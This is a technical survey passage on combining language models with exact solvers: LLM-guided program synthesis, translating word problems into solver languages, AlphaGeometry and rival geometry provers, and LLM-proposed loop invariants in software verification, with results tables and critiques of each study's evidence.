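In program synthesis, an exact search can use the language model's failed attempts. An enumerative synthesiser takes a grammar, which lists the building blocks of a small programming language, and a specification of what the program must do. It generates programs from the grammar and tests each one against the specification. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so the order in which the synthesiser tries them strongly affects how long the search takes.

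Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024), in *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, took that order from the model's mistakes. They assumed that a correct program usually resembles the incorrect ones. A failed program for finding the largest of three numbers, for instance, will probably still contain "if" and "greater than or equal to". Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 gets up to six tries at the problem, and the SMT solver Z3 checks each complete program.
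2. If all of them fail, a program counts how often they used each rule of the grammar.
3. It turns the counts into probabilities, so that common rules become cheap and rare ones expensive.
4. The synthesiser searches for a program, trying cheap combinations first.

Without smoothing, a rule that the model never used would have a probability of zero, and the search could never find a program that needs it. Li and colleagues therefore smooth the counts for their A* search, which always extends the partial program with the lowest estimated total cost. They replace each count w with 10 × ((w + 1)/10)^0.4. An unused rule gets a weight of about 4 and a rule used 99 times gets about 25, so the second is only about six times as likely as the first.

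They tested this on 609 problems from a program synthesis competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. One search drew programs at random according to the probabilities, and the other was A*. In another version, the synthesiser called GPT-3.5 repeatedly during the search. It gave the model the unfinished program and, later, a candidate program with an input on which it failed. It then added the helper functions the model suggested to the grammar. The table gives the number of problems solved.

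| Search | No guidance | Weights from failed programs | Model consulted during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 189 | 245 | 370 |
| A* | 309 | 322 | 408 |

The weights improved the weaker search by 30% and A* by only 4%. Consulting the model during the search helped much more, probably because the model then had information from the search that it lacked at the start.

The model followed by the weighted A* search solved 488 problems, compared with 303 for the model alone and 415 for cvc5, a leading synthesis tool. The search solved 185 of the 306 problems on which the model had failed. This result strongly supports handing failed problems to a solver but is weak evidence for using the model's failed attempts to weight the search, because Li and colleagues did not report results for the model followed by an unweighted A* search. Of the 185 problems, 168 were about bit vectors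 (fixed-length strings of bits), and in that category A* alone solved almost as many problems without the weights (253) as with them (262).

The two versions of A* solved noticeably different problems. Li and colleagues think the weights make the search worse at finding short programs and better at finding long ones. cvc5 could solve some problems that their methods could not, and these tended to have short solutions with unusual operators, where a model's predictions would mislead a search.

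Bad guidance can do far more damage than this. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) tested rule weights in the style of *HYSYNTH* (2024), whose own weights had cut the number of programs tried on its example puzzle from 450,000 to 220,000. On 587 bit-vector tasks where the model's proposals were nearly always wrong, a search without guidance solved 302, while two search methods using the weights solved 102 and 57. The weights ranked rules missing from the proposals so low that the search could not reach them within its limits.

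The Narcissus system instead uses the same proposals to score rules. It scores each rule by how often it appears in the same position in the proposals, and adds a fixed minimum to every score so that no rule is excluded. It solved 350 of the bit-vector tasks. It also solved 40 of 100 abstract puzzles with coloured grids, compared with 13 for the model's proposals and 4 for the unguided search.

Hinnerichs and colleagues argue that with this minimum, wrong proposals can delay finding a solution but never rule it out. The scores do have this property, but one of the two search methods keeps only the 1,000 best candidates and discards the rest. They concede that this method can lose the solution if the scores are misleading early on. A complete search must eventually return to every candidate it has postponed. *Distance-Guided Search in Program Synthesis with Imperfect LLM Solutions* describes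 such a search, which builds programs from pieces close to parts of the model's answer. On 80 tasks, it solved some that neither the model nor the search could solve alone.

The Narcissus experiments also compared this use of failed programs with another round of feedback. On 160 puzzles, returning the failures to the model with error messages raised the number solved from 7 to 8. A search guided by proposals from the same model solved about 21.

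### Passing the attempts to a reasoning model

SOFAI-LM's slow component is a reasoning model, so it can take as input any text the controller puts in the prompt. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* compares three prompts for it. One contains only the original problem, another adds a single attempt by the fast model, and the third adds every attempt with its feedback. The paper calls the single attempt the best one. For graph colouring this is the attempt with the highest score, but in the pseudocode for debugging it is the last attempt.

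On graph colouring, prompting with only the problem gave the highest success rate and usually the shortest time for all four pairs of models. The order reversed on debugging, where success rose when the prompt included one attempt and rose again with the full history, though runs generally took longer.

The researchers conjecture that the difference comes from how much of a wrong answer has to change. Each program has only one planted bug, so a failed repair is mostly correct code and the reasoning model can concentrate on a small part of it, whereas a wrong colouring may need changes everywhere.

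A colouring with only one bad edge can still need many changes to repair. Suppose a path of 50 vertices has two colours that alternate correctly within each half, but vertices 25 and 26 have the same colour, so one of the 49 edges is bad. Recolouring vertex 26 just moves the clash to the next edge, and a full repair has to swap the colours of all 25 vertices in one half. A reasoning model given this colouring could easily keep trying to fix the one bad edge, when starting again from the end of the path would be simpler.

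The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment does not test it in isolation. The history of a debugging problem also includes hidden test results, which add information in a way that a list of clashes does not. The test results cannot fully explain the benefit, though, because a single attempt without them also helped.

The evidence from the largest graphs is also weak. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek R1 should answer the bare problem the same way whether or not Granite has tried it first. It solved only 2% of the 25-vertex graphs alone, so giving it the bare problem can have added at most two percentage points to the loop's own result, and that prompt cannot have beaten the other two by more than that. The results on smaller graphs, which DeepSeek solved more often, are stronger evidence.

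Whether a repair is local also depends on how tight the constraints are. With a third colour available, recolouring vertex 25 alone would fix the path. The useful amount of context may therefore vary as much between two colouring problems as between colouring and debugging, so a designer would have to test different amounts on the problems the system will receive.

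## Translating a problem from words into the solver's language

In SOFAI-v2, DSATUR can take over at once because the problem is already a list of edges and a number of colours. Most real problems are stated in words. A school that wants an exam timetable has class lists and a page of English rules that no solver can process. Since 2023, many systems have had the language model write a formal specification of the problem instead of proposing an answer. The solver then runs every time, even when the model could have solved the problem alone.

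### The division of labour

Two papers from the spring of 2023 set the pattern. In one of them, *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate the facts, rules and question of a logic problem from English into a formal language. A solver suited to the kind of problem, such as Z3 or a theorem prover, then worked out the answer, and a simple program or the model itself put the result back into words. If the solver returned an error message, the model received the message, its faulty formula and some examples of common mistakes, and tried again until the formula ran or it reached the limit on tries. Over five sets of questions, the system outperformed the same model reasoning step by step without a solver by an average of 18.4%.

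*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) did the same for planning. The planning language PDDL splits a problem into a domain file for the actions and a problem file for the objects, starting state and goal. In LLM+P, a person writes the domain file once, GPT-4 writes a problem file for each new task, a planner finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. Liu and colleagues compared writing PDDL to translating between human languages, which language models already did well.

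With one worked example in the prompt, LLM+P solved 90% of its 20 Blocksworld tasks, while GPT-4 planning on its own solved 30%. Without the example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any of the seven domains tested. Even with the example, it solved none in Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor and are not allowed to step on painted tiles.

### One puzzle, line by line

The following puzzle is a worked example from *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025). Three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. In the solver's language, every name, lunch and colour becomes a variable whose value is a house number.

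| In words | As constraints |
|---|---|
| Arnold, Peter and Eric live in different houses | arnold, peter, eric from 1 to 3, all different |
| Each has a different lunch: spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza | spaghetti, cheese, pizza from 1 to 3, all different |
| Each has a different favourite colour: yellow, white or red | yellow, white, red from 1 to 3, all different |
| The people who love red and yellow are neighbours | abs(red − yellow) = 1 |
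| The spaghetti eater loves yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| The pizza eater lives next to the person who loves red | abs(pizza − red) = 1 |
| Peter lives directly left of the spaghetti eater | peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| Eric eats spaghetti | spaghetti = eric |

The names, lunches and colours can each be ordered in six ways, which makes 216 arrangements. Only one satisfies every line. In that arrangement, Arnold is in house 1 with pizza and white, Peter is in house 2 with grilled cheese and red, and Eric is in house 3 with spaghetti and yellow.

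Translating these puzzles involves some guessing. The original clues mention "the person who loves the spaghetti eater", which means the person who eats spaghetti. A literal translation would instead refer to someone who loves that person.

### Errors that stop the solver and errors that do not

Some mistakes stop the run. A missing bracket or an unknown name produces an error message, and if no sequence of actions can reach the goal, the planner reports that no plan exists. Liu and colleagues print a Blocksworld file that GPT-4 wrote without a worked example, and it contains both kinds of mistake. GPT-4 described the robot's free arm as "empty", a word the domain file doesn't define, so the planner would reject the file.

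GPT-4 also left out the fact that block b1 is on the table. A planner treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so b1 would be neither on the table nor on another block, and the arm could never pick it up. Because the goal requires b1 to be on top of b2, the planner would find no plan even after someone corrected the unknown word.

Other mistakes give the solver a well-formed problem that differs from the user's. If the model omits the constraint that the three lunches are in different houses, the puzzle has 12 solutions, and a solver asked for one solution returns the first it finds. If the model confuses left with right and writes peter = spaghetti + 1, the puzzle still has exactly one solution, but it is the mirror image of the correct one, with Eric in house 1 and Arnold in house 3. In the Blocksworld task, if the model omitted the goal that b4 sits on b1, the solver would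 return a valid plan of 10 actions instead of 12, with b4 still on the table.

The solver's guarantee covers only the problem as written, as with the edge left out of the example graph, and Pan and colleagues state the same condition for Logic-LM. A separate checker that reads the same file would not catch the mistake, because the mirror-image answer satisfies every constraint in the file. Catching it requires comparing the answer or the constraints with the original words, which usually takes a person or another language model.

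A solver's reply of "no solution" is ambiguous. In a puzzle that must have a solution, it shows that the translation is wrong. But a school's timetable rules may themselves conflict, and then "no solution" is the correct answer. If a system treats the reply as an error and asks the model to fix it, the model can make the problem solvable by deleting one of the school's rules.

Some silent mistakes can be detected from the solver's results. For example, a puzzle that should have one solution but has 12 probably lacks a constraint. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such signs to repair translations. When several answers fit, the solver looks for a single extra fact that would leave only one, and the language model judges whether that fact follows from the text or from common knowledge. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver keeps the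 consistent set in which the model had the most confidence. This repairs many imperfect translations but loses the guarantee, because the solver may drop a rule that the user stated. The method would not catch the reversed clue about Peter, which causes no contradiction and leaves one answer.

Comparing two translations can help catch errors. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn the same reasoning into two logic programs, one directly and one from a stricter restatement, and treat large differences between them as a sign of a translation error. Over three rounds of these checks, translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero, but the paper describes them as syntax errors, which a solver would have reported anyway. The same model also writes both programs, so it can misread a sentence the same way twice.

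### DUPLEX: a small model first, then a large one

*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of formal language the model has to write. In LLM+P, the model must produce a whole problem file, and one wrong name can ruin it. DUPLEX uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, only to extract facts from the text. The prompt lists the object types and relations that the domain file allows, and the model fills in a form with the objects, the relations that hold at the start and those that must hold at the end.

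For a request to put an apple on a plate, the form lists an apple, a table and a plate, states that the apple is on the table, and gives the goal that the apple is on the plate. A script checks the form for missing or malformed entries, fixes the simple ones, and copies the facts into a PDDL template, so the model never has to write correct PDDL syntax. Fast Downward then searches for a plan.

A larger model, GPT-4o, is used only when planning fails. It repairs the problem file using the planner's error output, and the planner runs again, in a loop. If the planner rejected the file because Qwen3-8B invented an object or relation, or left out something the task mentions, GPT-4o compares the file with the domain file and the original description.

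In the harder cases the file is valid but the search finds no plan, usually because the description leaves out a fact. A running microwave has its door closed, for example, but the text may not mention the door. GPT-4o has to work out which missing fact would make the goal reachable.

DUPLEX escalates from a small model to a larger one when the exact solver fails, and it uses the solver with both models. SOFAI-v2 instead calls its solver after the model has failed.

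Hua and colleagues tested the system on 160 tasks from eight planning-competition domains and on 12 household tasks such as setting a table or cleaning, which they ran 50 times each. The models had 60 seconds per task and the planner had 500.

| System | Competition tasks solved | Household runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o plans by itself | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 71.9% | 20.0% |
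| DUPLEX with the small model only | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| Complete DUPLEX | 97.5% | 83.5% |

The small model filling in a form beat the much larger GPT-4o writing the whole file when each had one pass. This is good evidence that the form makes translation easier. On the competition tasks, the small model's path failed 26 times, and escalating to GPT-4o solved 22 of those tasks. All 22 were in two domains. Success rose from 30% to 85% in Floortile and from 40% to 95% in Visitall, where a robot must visit every listed place. The small model needed no help in the other six domains. On the household runs, GPT-4o solved about two-thirds of the failures, but roughly 30% of the cleaning and office runs still failed.

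The gap between the complete system and LLM+P is less informative, because LLM+P had no chance to repair its files. The 600 household runs also cover only 12 different tasks, too few to predict success on new ones. The paper claims a gain in efficiency but reports only success rates, not running times.

The system sends a file to GPT-4o only if planning fails, so it doesn't catch a file that omits one of the user's goals but still produces a plan, often a shorter one. The repair step also assumes that every task is possible. If the task is to fetch something from a locked room without a key, GPT-4o could make the planner succeed by recording that the door is open. Hua and colleagues count a task as solved if a check confirms that the plan runs and reaches the goal, but they do not specify whether the check uses the generated file or a correct one. If it uses the generated file, both mistakes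 would count as successes.

They also acknowledge that people still have to write the domain files, that the repair loop may be too slow for real-time robot control, and that text alone can leave it unclear which object the user means.

### Where translation helped and where it hurt

He and Wang studied when translation is worthwhile by comparing GPT-4o reasoning step by step in words with GPT-4o writing a program for a solver, in Python or the logic language Prolog. If the program had a syntax error, GPT-4o could rewrite it up to ten times. The table gives the best solver result for each set of problems.

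| Problems | In words | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.7% |
| The same, working back from the answer | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| The same, with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Zebra puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Science questions (EntailmentBank) | 81.8% | 27.4% |

Zebra puzzles are larger versions of the three-house puzzle, and they benefit most from a solver because the number of arrangements grows so fast. He and Wang give this number as H! × F for H houses and F features, but each feature can be ordered independently of the others, so the number is (H!)^F. For six houses and six features, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Reasoning in words, GPT-4o solved none of the puzzles with at least five houses and five features. With Python and a solver, it solved 42.5% of the five-by-five puzzles and 12.5% of the six-by-six ones. CodeLlama-13B, a much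 weaker model, scored 35.2% over all sizes with a solver, more than GPT-4o scored in words.

GPT-4o's score on Zebra puzzles with Python depended heavily on the form of the program. Without a worked example, it often wrote its own solving procedure and skipped steps, and it scored 38.1%. With one example, which copied each sentence as a comment and put the matching constraint underneath, it scored 71.7%. This layout also lets a reader check the translation sentence by sentence.

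Even with the solver, accuracy fell from 100% on the smallest puzzles to 12.5% on the largest. Some of the Prolog programs ran out of memory. Translation errors probably contributed too, since larger puzzles have more clues and one bad constraint is enough to make the answer wrong. If a model translated each clue correctly 97% of the time, it would get all 20 clues of a puzzle right only 54% of the time.

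On the science questions, the trouble came from facts the text left unstated. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years and supplies 25 facts. Reasoning in words, GPT-4o used the fact that stars are light-years apart and answered "the distance between stars". In Prolog, it translated the facts one by one, but none of them states that the gap between two stars is a measurement. Its rule for choosing an answer therefore accepted only measures of how far an object moves, so the program would return "distance moved", even though the syntax is correct and the solver applies the rule as written.

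Translation probably hurts less than the 27.4% suggests. He and Wang tested these questions only in Prolog and without a worked example, and adding one nearly doubled the score on Zebra puzzles with Python. The small loss on school arithmetic is better evidence that translation can hurt when the search is easy and the rules are implicit.

### Newer models

Models released after GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, need a solver less on short problems. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared reasoning in words with reasoning through a solver for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, using three of the question sets that Logic-LM had used. Each model had one attempt and no error messages. All four scored above 96% on every set when reasoning in words, and the solver changed their average by between −0.25 and +0.63 percentage points. In 2023, Logic-LM had raised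 GPT-4's scores by about 12 points on each of two of these sets.

The solver still helped with long chains of deduction. On questions that needed 14 to 17 steps, the model scored 73.7% with the solver and 59.3% when reasoning in words, compared with 96.0% and 95.3% on questions that needed one or two. The researchers regard this advantage as an upper limit because they generated the questions from formal logic, which makes them easier to translate back.

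The solver does not get worse at long chains, so the fall from 96.0% to 73.7% comes mostly from translation. If the model leaves out a link or gives the same property two names, the solver can no longer prove or disprove the statement, and it returns "undetermined". This would explain why, on the longest chains, the solver route was right on 98% of the questions whose answer was "undetermined" but on only 58% of the true statements and 56% of the false ones.

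Models with one to four billion parameters often wrote formulas that the solver could not parse, while several with 14 to 32 billion came close to GPT-5. Models that reasoned well in words did not always translate well. GPT-5-nano answered 98.8% of one question set correctly when reasoning in words but 45.0% when using the solver.

Wang, Wei and colleagues report larger gains with a newer model, GPT-5.4. On a sample of ordering puzzles, it scored 76.6% in words, 88.7% with Logic-LM's method and 90.0% with their confidence-weighted constraints. But in the other study, GPT-5 scored 100% in words on puzzles from the same benchmark. The likely reason is that Wang, Wei and colleagues limited every output to 1,000 tokens, which cuts off long reasoning but leaves enough room for a short list of constraints. Their results show the value of a solver when output is limited, but are weaker evidence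 of what GPT-5.4 can do with more room.

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models translate problems into answer set programming, a logic language suited to rules with exceptions. For example, "Birds fly unless they are penguins" becomes a rule that any bird flies unless it can be shown to be a penguin. The solver, clingo, runs the program and returns its output, and the model then accepts the result or revises the program.

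Across all the benchmarks, the models averaged 51.3% alone and 78.0% with this loop. On Zebra-style puzzles with 12 houses and 12 features, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0% to 100% while writing about as many tokens as before.

Most of the gain came from revision, since the average without it was only 54.6%. Ishay and Lee sorted the faulty final programs that four reasoning models wrote for grid puzzles and unusual Sudokus:

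| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| No solution | 116 | 104 |
| Wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed 95% of the syntax errors but almost none of the errors of meaning. The number of wrong solutions rose slightly, probably because some programs that had failed to run now ran and gave a wrong answer. Programs with no solution were hard to repair because clingo's output did not show which rules conflicted. Ishay and Lee suggest having the solver extract a set of conflicting rules for the model to examine.

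The system is not sound, because the language model decides when to accept a result. The results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong 5.1% of the time, compared with 37.3% for DeepSeek V3, the only model in the test without built-in reasoning.

Putting a short guide to the solver's language in the prompt helped more than a long one. On four of the benchmarks, the average was 61.4% with no guide, 70.0% with a 22,000-token summary of the manual and 73.1% with a 2,600-token version. The number of missing constraints, which a solver cannot detect, was 46 with no guide, 66 with the long guide and 32 with the short one.

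The formal language also has to suit the problem. Ishay and Lee compared SMT with answer set programming, giving neither version a guide. SMT did better on the largest grid puzzles, 72.2% against 56.2%, perhaps because training data contains far more SMT code. On questions about rules with exceptions, SMT scored about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while answer set programming scored 84% to 93%. SMT has no direct way to assume that something is false until a fact shows otherwise. On one set of these questions, the SMT version answered "unknown" 94.5% of the time, although "unknown" was the correct answer to only about a third of the questions. A system that handles both kinds of problem therefore needs a way to choose between solvers.

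## Running the solver first and the model second

DUPLEX calls its larger model only after the planner has failed. Other systems use this order for the whole problem, running the exact solver first and giving the language model only what the solver could not finish.

Running the solver first suits problems where it settles easy cases faster than a model can write an answer, since there is then no reason to ask the model first. It also helps if the solver fails quickly. DSATUR is complete, so on a hard graph it keeps running without indicating that a suggestion would help. By contrast, a program that applies a fixed set of rules until they produce nothing new will stop, often within seconds. If it stops without an answer, the problem needs something the rules cannot produce, such as an extra point in a geometric diagram, which a language model can suggest.

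As in the basic loop, a bad suggestion only wastes time, because the solver tests each one by rerunning with it. But the system is incomplete, since no other solver takes over if every suggestion fails.

### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which proves plane geometry theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its exact solver is a deduction engine with two parts. One applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". The other writes relations between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them. For example, it deduces from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d that b = d, because both equal half of a + c. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither adds a new fact, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary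 processors.

A simple case is the theorem that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and deduces everything it can, but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and adds one construction, the midpoint D of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two new facts: BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.

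Adding the midpoint D is safe because every segment has one, so the proof assumes nothing beyond the original problem. The system must reject a point that does not exist, such as the intersection of two parallel lines, because adding it could introduce a false assumption. Harder problems need more rounds; for example, AlphaGeometry's proof for one 2015 olympiad problem adds three points.

The engine also produced the model's training data. A program drew random diagrams, and the engine deduced what it could from each. The program then traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This process used no human proofs and produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with added points. The model has 151 million parameters, far fewer than a general-purpose language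 model.

AlphaGeometry does not rely on a single suggestion. It keeps up to 512 sequences of constructions under consideration, for up to 16 rounds. Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards that its input language could express:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
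| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Gold medallists would have averaged an estimated 25.9 on the same problems, based on their contest scores. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when it kept only 8 sequences instead of 512. It also solved 21 when the model trained only on proofs with added points. Trinh and colleagues conclude that learning the engine's ordinary deductions helps the model choose points, since a useful point depends on what the engine can deduce from it.

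### Wu's algebraic method

The earlier record was 10 of these 30 problems, which Trinh and colleagues credited to a method that Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. Wu's method places the diagram in coordinates, turns the assumptions and the goal into polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the assumptions force the goal. In the triangle example, B can be at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC then becomes 4x = 0, and the goal of equal angles becomes 2xy = 0. Since 2xy is a multiple of 4x, the goal follows without adding a midpoint.

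The method can in principle decide all 30 problems, but its polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory. Its proofs are also long calculations that people cannot easily follow.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran Wu's method with existing geometry software in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024). It solved 15 of the 30 problems, and the software could not express four of the others. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. On the remaining 11 problems, it ran out of memory within five minutes.

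Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a language model. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, because Wu's method proved two of the five theorems AlphaGeometry had missed. The model had raised the engine's score by 11 problems, but Wu's method could solve five of those, so only six depended on the model.

### AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, improved the language model, the deduction engine and the exchange between them. They rewrote the engine to run more than 300 times faster. On 25 olympiad problems that the engine cannot solve alone, the time it took to run out of deductions fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. This speed matters because the engine has to run out of deductions after every unhelpful suggestion from the model.

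The new engine can also handle two names for the same point. Suppose the goal is to prove that the intersection X of lines a and b lies on a certain circle. The model can add a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are the same point, and X is on the circle. The original engine treated differently named points as different points, so it could not use this argument.

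In the first AlphaGeometry, the model saw only the problem and its own earlier constructions. AlphaGeometry2 also gives it three lists of facts:

- those the engine has proved
- those that would also follow if the goal were true
- those that hold in a numerical drawing of the diagram but are in neither of the other lists

Several searches with different settings and models run at once, and they share any facts they prove about the original diagram.

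AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems of the earlier test. It also solved 42 problems in a set of 50, compared with 27 for the first AlphaGeometry. That set covers the olympiads from 2000 to 2024 and includes problems that the old input language could not express. AlphaGeometry2 solved one problem from the 2024 contest in under 30 seconds by adding a single point. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50, so the other 26 solutions depended on added points.

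When the model gave only its most likely suggestion for which points to add, with no search, the system solved 2 of those 26 problems. With 32 varied suggestions it solved 9, and with the full search it solved all 26. The two problems it attempted but failed to solve call for advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues note that a proof without these techniques would need more added points and more time.

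*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, a system that competed in the 2025 olympiad. It divides the work in the same way, so a trained model suggests constructions and an engine makes the deductions.

### Hand-written rules instead of a model

Purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce new geometric objects, and the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives this as the reason a language model is needed. However, a short program that adds points at random can introduce them too. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such programs work.

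HAGeo, which uses no neural network, first runs an engine like AlphaGeometry's. If that fails, it draws the diagram with numerical coordinates and looks for points in special positions, such as the point where three lines meet or a segment's midpoint that also lies on another line or circle. It also considers reflections, feet of perpendiculars and some random constructions. It picks one candidate at random, repeats this for six rounds, and runs the engine on the enlarged diagram. If that fails too, it starts again with a new set of points, up to a few thousand times.

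Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad-level problems, which are harder on average than the original 30:

| Source of the added points | Original 30 | New 409 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 24 | 177 |
| Random choice | 25 | 204 |
| HAGeo's rules | 28 | 263 |

The random and rule-based versions had up to 4,096 attempts per problem on the first set and 2,048 on the second. With 8,192 attempts on the second set, the random version solved 218 problems and the rule-based version solved 287. AlphaGeometry's score is 24 instead of 25 because Duan and colleagues found a mistake in its proof of a 2020 problem, which assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. This kind of error can come from a fault in the engine but not from a bad suggestion by the model.

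The systems in the table differ in more than their use of a language model, so the table does not show that the model contributes nothing. HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for one point. On the 409 problems, Duan and colleagues limited AlphaGeometry to 16 sequences at a time to fit it on their 64-core machine.

The results weaken the original evidence for the model. Trinh and colleagues compared the model with fixed rules that solved 18 problems, but random points with a better engine solved 25. Much of AlphaGeometry's gain over its engine may therefore have come from trying many points, whether or not the model chose them well.

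A fast engine makes this strategy practical. At the average running times Duan and colleagues measured on the original 30 problems, 4,096 runs on 64 cores would take about 46 minutes with AlphaGeometry's engine and two minutes with theirs. With so many quick attempts, the quality of any one suggestion matters less.

The quality of the points still matters. With the same engine and the same number of attempts, HAGeo's rules solved 59 more of the 409 problems than random choice did. A test of the language model would also need to keep the engine and the number of attempts fixed and change only the source of the points.

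*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on each of two engines. With AlphaGeometry's engine, AlphaGeometry's own model solved 25 of the 30 problems, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training, solved 17 each. A new engine solved 16 problems alone. With that engine, the two general models again solved 17 each, and a model with seven billion parameters solved 22 after training on 100,000 synthetic problems.

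Training for the task clearly helps, but the comparison does not include randomly chosen points, so it cannot show whether a trained model does better than random choice. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 of the original problems, only two more than HAGeo, and that gap is too small to settle the question.

### VeriBMC and loop invariants

Software verification also suits the solver-first order. A verifier tries to prove that a program behaves correctly for every possible input, and loops are the main obstacle because they can run any number of times. In this program, the last line is the claim to prove:

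```
x = 1;  y = any whole number
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x;  x = x + 1
assert y < 10
```

A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every round preserves, so it also holds when the loop ends, however many rounds it runs. To be useful, it must also imply the claim when the loop ends. "x ≥ 1" is an invariant, but it doesn't imply the claim because it doesn't restrict y. "y < 10" would imply the claim, but it isn't an invariant because it can be false at the start.

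The loop invariant "x = 1 or x + y = 11" proves that y is at most 0 when the loop ends. It holds at the start because x is 1. Each round sets y to 10 − x and then raises x by one, so afterwards x + y = 11. When the loop ends, x is greater than 10, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0.

No program can find a suitable invariant for every loop, but a verifier can often check a proposed one. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built VeriBMC on this basis. It works on programs in C with an existing verifier, ESBMC, which passes the logical formulas to SMT solvers. The language models are small enough to run on a company's own machines, so no code has to leave the building. The system has three phases:

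- **Phase 0:** ESBMC tries to verify or refute the program as it stands.
- **Phase 1:** If ESBMC cannot decide, a program lists simple comparisons between two variables, or between a variable and a constant in the loop. ESBMC keeps those that are invariants and tries to prove the claim from all of them together.
- **Phase 2:** If that fails, the language model proposes an invariant. Its prompt lists the statements that ESBMC has proved, disproved or left undecided. If the proposal fails as a whole, VeriBMC splits it into parts, keeps the ones that ESBMC can prove, and tries them with the earlier facts. This repeats until a proof succeeds or time runs out.

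On the example program, phase 1 has at most 60 comparisons to test. It keeps "x ≥ 0" and "x ≥ 1", which are not enough to complete the proof. The model might then propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The proposal as a whole fails because y can start at any value. VeriBMC splits the proposal, discards "y = 0" and completes the proof with the other part. The two comparisons from phase 1 were not needed.

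Pirzada and colleagues tested five language models on 499 programs, with a limit of ten minutes per program. Phase 0 settled 114 programs and phase 1 another 75, so 38% needed no language model. In phase 2, at least one configuration solved each of another 248 programs, and none solved the remaining 62. The best single configuration used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and solved 431 programs. CPAchecker, the strongest traditional verifier in the comparison, solved 282. In each configuration, up to 14 of the successes hold only if integers can grow without limit, but integers in a real C program can overflow.

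To see what the symbolic facts add, the researchers removed phase 1 and accepted the model's proposals only as a whole. The table leaves out successes that depend on unbounded integers.

| Language model | Without symbolic facts | Complete system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 414 | 414 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 395 | 410 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 367 | 370 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 319 | 341 | +22 |
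| Llama 3.1 8B | 294 | 330 | +36 |

Phase 1 did not increase the number of programs solved with the strongest model. The model itself solved 303 programs without phase 1 and 228 with it, exactly 75 fewer, so simple comparisons only replaced some of its work. The paper's headline totals put the complete system ahead with this model, 431 to 428, but 431 is the best of three runs and 428 is a single run. The other two runs of the complete system also solved 428.

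The weakest model gained most, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the symbolic facts, because the reduced version also lacked the step that splits a failed proposal and keeps the good parts. That step probably helps a model that often gets part of an invariant wrong. Removing one feature at a time would separate the two effects.

Calling the model less often did not reliably save time either. With GPT-OSS-120B, the complete system took 5.2 hours over the whole test and the reduced version 4.7. With Llama 3.1 8B, the complete system took 8.6 hours and the reduced version 10.0. The researchers also tried adding ESBMC's counterexamples, the specific values on which an invariant fails, to the prompt. This did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially for the smaller models, so the final system sends only the three lists.

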